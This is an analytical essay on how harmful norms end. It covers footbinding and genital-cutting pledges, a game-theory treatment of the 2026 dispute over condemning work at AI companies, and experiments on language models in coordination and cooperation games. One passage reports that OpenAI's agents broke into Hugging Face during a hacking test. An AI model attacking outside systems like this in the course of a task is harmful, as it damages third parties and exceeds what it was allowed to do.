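Reformers can spare people from abandoning a harmful norm alone by getting many to abandon it together. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) argues that China gave up footbinding this way after about a thousand years. An imperial attempt to abolish the practice in 1665 and an edict in 1847 had both failed. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave the unbound daughters someone to marry. Chinese reformers later took up the idea, and the society they founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

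Mackie's argument depends on two thresholds: the size at which a pledge group benefits its own members, and the tipping point at which everyone else does better to stop binding too. Suppose that when *n* other families out of 100 have stopped binding their daughters' feet, a family that binds gets 0.1*n*, because bound feet have become a rarer advantage, and a family that doesn't gets 0.4*n* − 10. If everyone binds, each family gets 0. Pledge members do better than 0 once each is joined by more than 25 others, but outsiders still do best to bind until 34 families have stopped. A group between those sizes can therefore survive without converting anyone. Now suppose its publicity convinces people that bound feet are worth 3 less and natural feet 3 more. The tipping point drops to 14, which the group already exceeds, so the remaining families stop binding too.

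On this account, education can change people's attitudes for years before they all suddenly change their behavior. Mackie therefore advises reformers to measure their progress by attitudes.

The anthropologist Hill Gates objected that rural women almost never remembered hearing of a campaign against footbinding. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women to argue that binding kept small girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that it died out when factories made the girls' work worthless. Mackie replied that the two explanations are compatible, since families weighed a daughter's marriage prospects against the need for her labour.

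rosehadshar (2022), in *How moral progress happens*, compared the evidence for each account. Bossen and Gates found that girls who did handwork for income had about twice the odds of having bound feet. Another analysis of mostly the same data, which controlled for such things as birth year and wealth, found them only 1.24 times as likely to be bound. But that analysis also found that girls who knew about the government's ban were no less likely to have bound feet. The essay's tentative conclusion, after about a week of research, is that the campaign hastened the end of footbinding in cities by years or perhaps decades, while economic change would have ended it in the countryside anyway. This seems about right, and it means that Mackie's best example supports pledges less strongly than the speed of the collapse suggests.

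Taiwan poses another problem for the pledge account. According to *What led to the demise of foot binding*, the share of adult women there with bound feet fell from 68% to 11% between 1905 and 1920. A drop that large among adults must include many women who unbound their feet, whereas the campaigns before 1905 had discouraged parents from binding their daughters' feet but had not led women with bound feet to unbind them.

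### Neighbours who differ

Mackie proposed that pledges could also end female genital cutting in Africa, which he thought families continued for the same reason. He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students in which about 60% of the women wanted the practice abolished, yet 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal, starting in Malicounda, had invented the joint pledge without having heard of his theory. Development agencies went on to spend millions of dollars a year on programmes in which families publicly declare that they have stopped.

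*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested the assumption behind these programmes. In its simplest version of the theory, a successful marriage is worth *b* to a family, cutting a daughter is a loss of *c*, and a marriage succeeds only between families with the same practice. If a share *x* of families cut, cutting yields *bx* − *c* on average and not cutting yields *b*(1 − *x*). With *b* at 10 and *c* at 2, cutting yields more than not cutting when *x* is above 60% and less when it is below. Every village should therefore drift towards either all families cutting or none.

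The researchers checked this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, with about 2,300 girls who were starting school. Parents might not answer truthfully, so the team used other evidence. Families there put henna on a girl's feet in childhood only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked the girls about cutting during a routine medical examination. The cutting rate was 100% in one community. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap between high and low.

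A village could still contain two groups of families, each marrying only among themselves and each with its own norm. If so, attitudes should fall into two clusters. Efferson and colleagues tested whether 2,260 adults more readily associated good words with cut or uncut girls, and the scores formed a single cluster. Families who cut and families who don't seem to routinely live next door to each other.

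This rules out the idea that a whole village is trapped in a practice that no family can safely abandon. It doesn't rule out social influence, and the researchers don't claim that it does, since some families in every community told them they would refuse a marriage over cutting. Villages can also be mixed when each family stops only after a certain number of others have. Suppose the thresholds for ten families are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Four families stop and six continue indefinitely, but if someone persuades one of the families with a threshold of 5 to stop, all the others follow.

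In such a village, it matters who makes the pledge. The University of Zurich warns in its account of the study that a public declaration may only attract families who were already inclined to stop. In the example, a ceremony for the first four families would change nothing. Dewedar quotes Efferson as saying that the team did not test any interventions and so can't rank them. The study therefore gives a reason to evaluate pledges but doesn't show that they fail.

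### Advertising a different focal point

People can also leave a focal point because another one becomes more conspicuous. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right at 5 a.m. on a Sunday. No driver could have started that change by example, but the government could announce a time, and everyone knew that everyone else had heard it. Mackie contrasts this with Pakistan, where people drive on the left and a religious party told the pious to drive on the right. The party withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents. A new focal point that reaches only some of the people who have to coordinate can be worse than the old one.

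For most norms, no government sets a date for the change, so people compete to move them. If people from opposite ends of a city had to bargain every day over where to meet, like the two friends in the negotiation game, each side would gain by making a place near itself the obvious one. They might put up a billboard saying "Meet here", or post messages calling anyone who met elsewhere a terrible person. Denouncing people who break a norm can advertise the norm in the same way. Everyone who sees the denunciation learns that some people will expect others to follow the norm, even if nobody finds the moral argument convincing.

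Like other advertising, it can provoke a reply. Suppose someone who wants change gains 2 by switching to the new norm, and followers of each norm lose 5 from disapproval whenever they meet a follower of the other.

| Loss on meeting the other side | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 5 for both sides | 30% |
| 5 for followers of the new norm, 10 for followers of the old | 20% |
| 10 for both sides | 40% |

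Harsher condemnation makes change easier if only the reformers use it, but harder than before if the defenders respond in kind. Andreoni and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the students who set their own penalties, writing that hostility between the two sides can perpetuate the status quo. A reformer who is considering denouncing people therefore needs to estimate how the other side will respond, which is probably harder to predict than whether the message will attract attention.

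### Useful norms can fall too

These methods work whether or not the old norm is harmful. If the ten colleagues had been keeping quiet about a prejudice, the same job offer would have brought it into the open. In the naming experiment, neither name was better, so a determined quarter of the group could presumably have replaced a good convention with a pointless one. Centola and colleagues point out that governments can exploit this by placing paid commenters in online discussions, a practice researchers have reported in China.

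Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin studied such a loss around the 2016 American presidential election. They found that Donald Trump's rise in popularity and eventual victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public, and that people punished someone less for expressing such a view where it was more popular. An election is in effect a very large, widely publicised poll. People who had kept a hostile opinion to themselves could learn from it that more of their neighbours agreed than they had thought, just as the Saudi husbands learned that their neighbours were more liberal than they had thought.

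Norms of honest dealing carry the same risk. Suppose a survey reveals that fewer people condemn cheats than everyone had assumed, so the sanction people expect in the earlier stag hunt falls from 4 to 2.5. People then need to be 67% confident that their partner will cooperate, up from 33%, and those who were cooperating with less confidence will stop. The group ends up worse off even though the survey was accurate and nobody's values changed.

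## Whether condemning work at AI companies helps slow the race

In the autumn of 2026, people who fear that AI could kill everyone argued over whether to create a norm against working for the companies that build it. Breaking the norm would bring mostly social penalties, and the people proposing it have no influence over many of the people racing to build AI. The dispute therefore tests what condemnation can do without a court or government to enforce it.

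On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Antonin (2026) writes in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon left two months before his shares vested and that his announcement drew more than 115 million views. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He did not call Anthropic evil. Antonin, an engineer writing on a personal blog, was harsher and asked everyone who had stayed to explain why.

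The essayist Scott Alexander, who opposes the position, named it "SURA". *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defines it as the view that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway. Under this view, a company that took the danger seriously would have to stop even if it expected its rivals to continue. Its employees would have to quit, including those who work on safety, and a country that took the danger seriously would have to restrict AI even if other countries did not.

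Alexander compares this with two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. He adapts the label from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. Plan C applies if nobody manages to arrange such a pause. The companies that care most about safety get ahead of the others, then agree to stop while their joint lead lasts. They use that time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and release their system just before a careless rival catches up. Alexander prefers Plan A, but he objects that SURA would give up Plan C as a backup for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause, or none.

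The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the need for a backup Alexander's strongest point. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, distinguishes between everyone obeying SURA and one more person quitting. Full obedience would ruin Plan C, while a few more resignations might help or hurt it, and he expects reasonable versions of the campaign to help both plans. He also puts the burden of proof on those who stay, since someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

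### Two companies

Whether stigma could slow a race depends on what kind of game the companies are playing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies can each race or pause. Each values finishing first at 10, finishing second at 2 and a mutual pause at 7. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, so racing is worth 6 on average. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

If the danger is fairly low, say a 10% chance of disaster when one company races and 20% when both race and cut corners, the expected payoffs are as follows.

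| | Pause | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 7, 7 | 1.8, 9 |
| **Race** | 9, 1.8 | 4.8, 4.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies race. Now raise the chances of disaster to 40% and 50%.

| | Pause | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 7, 7 | 1.2, 6 |
| **Race** | 6, 1.2 | 3, 3 |

The game has become a stag hunt. A company that expected its rival to pause would pause too, because a 40% chance of disaster makes racing alone worse than pausing together. The game changes when a lone racer's chance of causing a disaster passes 30%. Convincing companies that the danger is real can therefore turn the original game into a stag hunt without any sanction.

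Stigma changes both games, but by different amounts. The table shows a company's best choice when everyone who races loses the same amount in reputation, recruits and peace of mind.

| Loss to a company that races | Lower danger | Higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | race regardless | pause if over 64% sure the rival will |
| 1 | race regardless | pause if over 29% sure |
| 2.5 | pause if over 50% sure | pause regardless |
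| 3.5 | pause regardless | pause regardless |

Like any small sanction, mild stigma does nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it greatly reduces how much companies need to trust each other before they cooperate. So people who think AI companies are already frightened should expect more from condemnation than people who think the companies are mainly after money.

All of this assumes that both companies feel the stigma. If only one does, and it loses 3.5 by racing in the lower-danger game, it will pause even if its rival races, because 1.8 is better than 1.3 (4.8 − 3.5). The rival then races alone and gets a payoff of 9. A similar problem arises if the companies disagree about the danger. A company that sees the higher danger would prefer that both pause, but a rival that sees the lower danger will race regardless, and the first company then does better by racing too. Alexander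 wants to keep Plan C for roughly this situation.

Some critics would reject the payoffs themselves. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now would probably bring on an "AI winter", because investors would be scared off and the money would be hard to raise again. If a mutual pause were worth only 3, two companies in the lower-danger game would both be better off racing, and there would be no dilemma for a sanction to solve. A norm that forced them to pause would then itself be an evil Schelling point. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds this fear hard to understand. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it for good, and she thinks stopping too little is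 far more dangerous than stopping too much. The two disagree about how reversible a pause is, and experience with earlier technologies doesn't settle that question very well.

### Whether a careful company makes the race safer

Finishing first matters much more to a company than to everyone else. Suppose that outsiders care only about the chance of a disaster, and that a careless company racing alone would cause one 40% of the time. If a careful company races against it, the pressure raises the careless company's chance of causing a disaster, if it wins, to 50%. The careful company's chance, if it wins, is 20%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 35%, so the careful company has made the world safer by racing. This holds only while its own chance stays below 30%. If competition wears down its standards until that chance reaches 35%, the overall chance is 42.5%, and everyone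 else would be better off if it stopped, even if the careless company kept going.

Most of the dispute seems to be about this. Coxon, in the remark about cutting corners, claims that the careful company's figure is higher than it looks. On the other side, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, is mostly critical of Anthropic but says in its defence that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which would lower the careless company's figure too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws others into the race to superintelligence, that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate", and that a company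 could set an example from second place.

Nobody has measured these percentages, and each company has to estimate its own. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, centres his objection on this. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) takes from Alexander's own earlier essays the view that a plan should make the world better if everybody followed it. He argues that Plan C fails this test because it tells the good side to accelerate, and every side believes that it is good. He compares the plan to a much cruder American technological nationalism and argues that the two lead to practically the same actions.

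This could go wrong even if the companies are sincere. Using the numbers above, suppose two companies each put their own figure at 20% and the other's at 50%. Each concludes that by joining the race it will reduce the chance of disaster from 40% to 35%. If both are really at 50%, their joining has raised the chance to 50%.

Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He had never accepted that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also still supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and still uses Twitter, which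 he thinks is terrible, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

In each of these cases the better side can win without bringing about the thing it fears, but Ben Pace offers analogies in which winning would bring it about. In one, a second social media platform, as deadly as the first, recruits users by promising to reform once everyone has joined. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to end all life to stop another country from doing the same. In the last, a company working on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitors' staff.

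Pace's analogies fit better if a careful company would probably cause a disaster too, and Alexander's fit better if it probably wouldn't, so neither set can settle that question. Pace's also rely on the favorable assumption that some authority can stop everyone involved. In one, the Mexican government must decide what to do about a militia that plans to overthrow it before the drug cartels can, and it is able to arrest both groups. That is much closer to Plan A than to the case that worries Alexander, in which no authority can stop the rest of the race.

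### Pausing with the option to resume

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks SURA as defined is a strawman because it has no second step. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a leading company announces that it has stopped capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and product work. If other companies don't follow, it starts training again.

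The option to resume makes a large difference in the prisoner's dilemma. If one company stops for good, its rival can earn 9 by racing alone, compared with 7 for joining the pause. But if the first company will soon resume, the rival gains only a short head start. Suppose this is worth 0.5 on top of the 4.8 from an ordinary race. The rival then gets 5.3 by ignoring the pause and 7 by joining it, so it should join, even without stigma or any fear of disaster beyond what the lower figures already include.

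Being able to resume also makes the stag hunt easier. In the higher-danger game, a company that stops for good needs a 31% chance that its rival will follow, but a company that can resume after losing only 0.5 needs an 11% chance. This is the strongest argument for pausing first. To rebut it, SURA's opponents would have to show that the head start is much larger than these figures assume.

A rival may also join the pause and then cheat. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than access to computing power, so continued hidden research makes any hardware that escapes an agreement more useful. In the lower-danger game, a company that hid its work until it won would earn 9, and one caught early would earn 5.3. A company would gain by cheating if its chance of staying hidden were above 46%. The pause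 would then depend more on inspection than on others' approval.

Alexander suggested that a conditional pause is easier to ask of a company than an unconditional one. Irving disagrees, because a company that promises a conditional pause has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. The theory of categorical norms supports him. "We will stop if enough of the others have stopped" sets a threshold, unlike the categorical "We have stopped", and a company near that threshold can't be sure that others read the evidence the same way. A plain call to stop therefore has some advantage as a focal point, because people who have never met can predict what others will take it to mean.

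Irving's version only partly avoids the problem. He would let each company define the pause for its own teams and projects, which makes it easier to carry out but harder for a rival to check. One company might stop all training of its largest models, while another also stopped small experiments. He hopes the companies' definitions would converge over time, but until they did, two companies could each sincerely believe that the other had broken the pause first. His proposal also still includes a decision to resume, which is another threshold.

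Plan C has the same problem, but worse. Its companies are supposed to pause for exactly as long as their joint lead lasts, and each has to estimate that lead from what it can learn about secretive competitors. If one company believes the lead is three months and its partner believes it is one, the partner will want to resume while the first still has two months of safety work planned. Knowing this, the first may decide to resume a little early too. CA23 predicts that Anthropic won't have even a month available for a pause, and small errors would matter a great deal in a pause that short. This objection to Plan C looks stronger than the moral one.

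### Who leaves and who stays

Condemnation affects employees before it affects companies, and it affects some employees more than others. Disapproval from people who believe AI is dangerous may matter a lot to an engineer who shares their fear and probably has friends in common with them, but it matters little to one who thinks the danger is imaginary. A norm against working at an AI company could therefore drive out the employees who care about safety and leave the rest.

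Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that refusing an alignment job does nothing to slow the company down. Plenty of talented engineers want jobs at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so someone just as good will take any position that a worried candidate refuses. On this account, the replacement will be more interested in getting the current model ready for sale than in research that might still work on a far more capable one.

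Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 care about the danger. If shame drives out 20 of them and one in ten of their replacements cares, 12 people who care are left. If it would take 25 people threatening to resign together to stop a reckless release, the team has lost the ability to stop one. People who quit separately also have less influence than they would as a group. Halberstadt therefore recommends that people take the jobs but first publish the red lines that would make them leave, so that their friends can hold them to it.

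A commenter pointed out that perfect replaceability would be a reason to leave. If somebody else would do the job just as well, the person who cares is free to work for an outside group such as METR, which evaluates AI models and has trouble finding enough suitable people. The same commenter doubted the premise, suspecting that alignment jobs sometimes go unfilled or go to weaker candidates, partly because many acquaintances who hold such jobs seem unreliable or go through very unproductive periods. If that is common, a boycott does slow the work, though it slows alignment work, which hardly anybody in this dispute wants. (Some do. They argue that today's alignment methods mostly help companies to sell models sooner and make an alarming failure less likely to wake the public up.)

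Both sides are relying on impressions of the job market. Halberstadt also concedes that the argument would seem to justify taking a job in frontier research itself, and has no sharp answer to why it shouldn't. He falls back on the distinction that frontier research is obviously bad while alignment research is a borderline case. But if replacements are just as good, refusing the obviously bad job achieves nothing either. So either some people can't be fully replaced, or boycotting frontier research is mostly a way to avoid personal complicity. I expect the few people with rare skills to be hard to replace and everyone else to be almost fully replaceable, in which case a general call to quit would work poorly compared with persuading particular people.

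The selection effect weakens as the condemnation spreads, because an engineer can ignore the disapproval of an internet forum more easily than that of parents, neighbours and old friends. Candidates can also put pressure on a company without boycotting it. Amodei, as Mowshowitz quotes him, asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice decided it, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. The lost recruit is a sanction on an employer that may not share the norm at all. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and Mowshowitz notes that the signal is flawed because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it wants to hear about.

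### Saying how dangerous it is

Resigning and speaking out are separate acts, although SURA joins them. After Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there. In a statement that Antonin reproduces, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

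Coxon's version was probably more convincing to strangers, because he gave up his shares to deliver it. But if many employees privately hold such views and each thinks that saying so would be disloyal, a public statement from a senior colleague like Hubinger makes it safer for the next one to speak. It also gives outsiders better information than a resignation alone, since people leave companies for many reasons.

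Condemning those who stay could undo some of this. Buterin finds it natural to wonder whether people belong to a death cult if they expect AI to become powerful enough to destroy the world within three years and still build it at full speed. This reaction depends on them admitting the belief. An engineer at the same company who puts the danger at a thousandth of 1% does the same work and provokes much less anger. If critics punish employees for working there despite their fear, an employee can escape by quitting, keeping quiet about the fear, or arguing themselves out of it. The last two would not slow the company and would leave the public worse informed.

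Critics could reduce this effect by condemning the work in the same terms whatever the worker believes, and by giving credit for candour. That is hard in practice because admissions are so quotable. The company that talks most about the danger is also the most conspicuous target for accusations of ignoring it, and bystanders who want to be on the same side as each other tend to pick conspicuous targets. Grace thinks people exaggerate the danger of involving the public. Some of her acquaintances treat the public as a wild god that it would be foolish to wake. Nothing in the autumn's events contradicts her so far, but the evidence is limited to one widely read resignation.

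People in this dispute may also be mistaken about what others think. Alexander writes that older members of the AI safety community scorn Plan C and act as if everyone knew that somebody had debunked it, so new members don't realise it was ever an option. If so, some people who privately favour a backup plan may be keeping quiet about it. But his essay scored 515 on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community argues, and Irving's reply scored 438. Readers there can evidently approve of either position without much fear, at least when they vote anonymously. An anonymous poll that also asked people to guess the result would be a better test and would cost little.

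### The pacing letter and the proposals for a law

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Employees could sign without stopping work, and each did so alongside more than a thousand others. Their proposal would also bind every company, which is the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma.

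In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further, and that he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

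It is difficult to credit Coxon's resignation for any of this, because the letter came before it. So did the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test of their hacking skills. The journalist Matthew Yglesias didn't think much of the resignation when he first saw it, but he writes in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (2026) that it became a huge national story in the wake of the breach. In a quieter month, a resignation might have received little attention. The episode supports the fairly modest claim that when the public already has a reason to worry, an insider who gives something up can draw a great deal of attention to it.

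Attention is useful to SURA's supporters mainly if it produces a law. A 90-day wait would work poorly as an informal norm, because companies would disagree about when the clock had started and whether a model was strong enough to count. A regulator could announce one interpretation and commit to a penalty, which is how numerical limits survive elsewhere. The penalty would also apply to engineers and executives who feel no shame, which would avoid the selection problem. On this view, condemnation only has to help create a majority for rules that make racing unprofitable, and both people inside the companies and people who have left can contribute to that.

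The campaign could also fail at this stage. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, favours "building the brakes", so that societies can restrain AI if stronger evidence shows they must. He also warns that badly judged efforts can cause backlash or polarisation with no gain in safety, concentrate power, or give up ground to authoritarian governments. If calling AI workers evil became associated with one political party, the other might defend them for that reason, moving the tipping point for a law further away.

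An American law would still not cover companies in other countries. Amodei answers, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States can slow China down in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the two-company model, restraint is rational without further help only when the danger is high enough to make the race a stag hunt, and even then each side needs some confidence in the other. If either government thinks the danger is low, it will want inspections and penalties before it agrees to stop, and condemning engineers in San Francisco is unlikely to change its mind.

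## How language models coordinate and punish

Companies now run AI systems in groups, where the best action for one system can depend on what the others do. Researchers have therefore tested large language models, the text-trained systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, on many of the games that economists designed for people. Models differ widely and companies replace them within months, so a result may hold only for the models tested.

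### Matching without talking

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on the multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered for a 2010 study. In one version players picked an answer, and in another they scored only if they picked the same answer as a partner they could not contact. The main comparison used models from 2024 and 2025 that anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 3 series, Alibaba's Qwen 2 series and OpenAI's GPT-oss. The researchers asked each question 90 times, with the answers in three random orders.

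The score is the coordination index multiplied by the number of available answers. Players who choose at random score about 1, and players who all agree on one of five answers score 5.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

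Models from one family matched each other about as often as people did, and sometimes more often. But the models matched nearly as often when they weren't trying to. On the Nottingham questions, trying to match raised people's score by 0.98, Llama's by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. So most of the models' agreement looks like primary salience, in which the same answer happens to come to mind, whereas people gained a lot from thinking about their partner. People also did clearly better on the Nottingham questions than a pool of models from all three families.

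The models' mistakes show which options stand out to them. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match each other mostly chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever option came first. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, models switched to Ontario, the only one in Canada. They then scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but a person and a model would still have failed to match. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

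A high score among models is weak evidence that they coordinate well with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the score for trying to match was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone. Telling the model that it came from the same city as its partner reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

More reasoning did not improve coordination. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first item on a shuffled list. When told to answer like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league, which is a reasonable clue but too obscure for most partners to use.

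The models did better at a version of the disc game, where players can use the layout to coordinate. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with recorded human choices, the pair earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. Assigning every disc to the nearer player would have earned the pair 66 points with the same human choices. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost 42 points between them.

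### Copies of one model

Many systems run several copies of the same model, each with its own instructions and memory. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) examines which problems such copies can solve without communicating. In one example, two copies play a battle of the sexes game and both choose the same option, for payoffs of 3 and 2. If they had randomised as the game's mixed equilibrium requires, they would have averaged 1.2 each.

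Being alike is a disadvantage when the copies need to do different things, such as searching different rooms. Suppose two copies each independently choose room A with probability *p* and room B otherwise. They choose different rooms with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. If the model chooses A 90% of the time, the copies split up only 18% of the time. A strong shared habit helps copies find a focal point, but it also makes it hard for them to divide up work unless somebody gives them different roles.

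### Cooperation across developers and generations

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The newest models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. In six coordination games, including two stag hunts and a focal-point game, each model's choices matched its partner's in 62% to 85% of rounds.

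That figure shows that the models are similar to one another, but not how often they reach the better equilibrium in a stag hunt. Two models that always chose hare, the safer option that leaves both worse off than hunting stag together, would match in every round and count as perfectly coordinated. The average also includes matching pennies, a different game in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching.

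The models differed far more in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed sharply between generations of small models, rising at one company and falling at another.

| | Earliest | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
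| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

These six models faced the same range of opponents, so they can be compared fairly. But neither trend holds consistently in larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% versus 56.2%).

The gap between the most and least cooperative models deserves more caution, partly because they faced different opponents. Affonso had the largest models play only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The smaller models also played each other, and some of those opponents hardly ever cooperated. This may account for part of the difference between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, but not all of it, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after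 its opponent had just cooperated, compared with 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

In a repeated game between two players, the simplest sanction is to stop cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 did this readily, cooperating only 4.5% of the time after a defection. But players can't punish a defection in the last round, because no rounds follow it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 56% to 57%. People in similar experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. It thus seems that Gemini's cooperation depended on the threat of retaliation and that much of Claude's did not. Affonso suspects that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but the games can't test this.

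### How a population settles on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how conventions spread through groups of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They tested four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see the results of its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger population.

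At first the copies rarely chose the same letter. Then one letter became more common, and soon every copy was choosing it. All the models except Llama 2 reached a shared convention within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also reached one, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

Some letters won more often than others, though each should have won about equally often if all were equally attractive. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M and compared the letter chosen by a copy with no memory to the letter whole populations settled on.

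| | First choices of M, by copies with no memory | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of these first choices differed reliably from an even split (Claude's 26 out of 40 could fairly easily be chance), yet both Llama populations ended on M every time. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and traced its origin in Llama 3.1. Whichever letter a copy had used, it almost always repeated it after one success and switched after one failure. The letters began to differ after two failures in a row, when a copy that had just failed with Q switched to M 85% of the time, but one that had just failed with M switched to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, M accounted for about 56% of choices. Copies then met M more often, succeeded with it more often and repeated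 it, until Q disappeared.

A developer who tested one copy at a time, with no history, would have found no preference. Such a test could also miss a convention that harms somebody, but the experiment used only letters, and the researchers leave norms about gender, race and similar matters to future work. A copy that departed from the convention lost points for failing to match, and nobody punished it further.

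Once a population had settled on one letter, the researchers added copies that always chose the other and counted how many it took to get the rest to switch.

| | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
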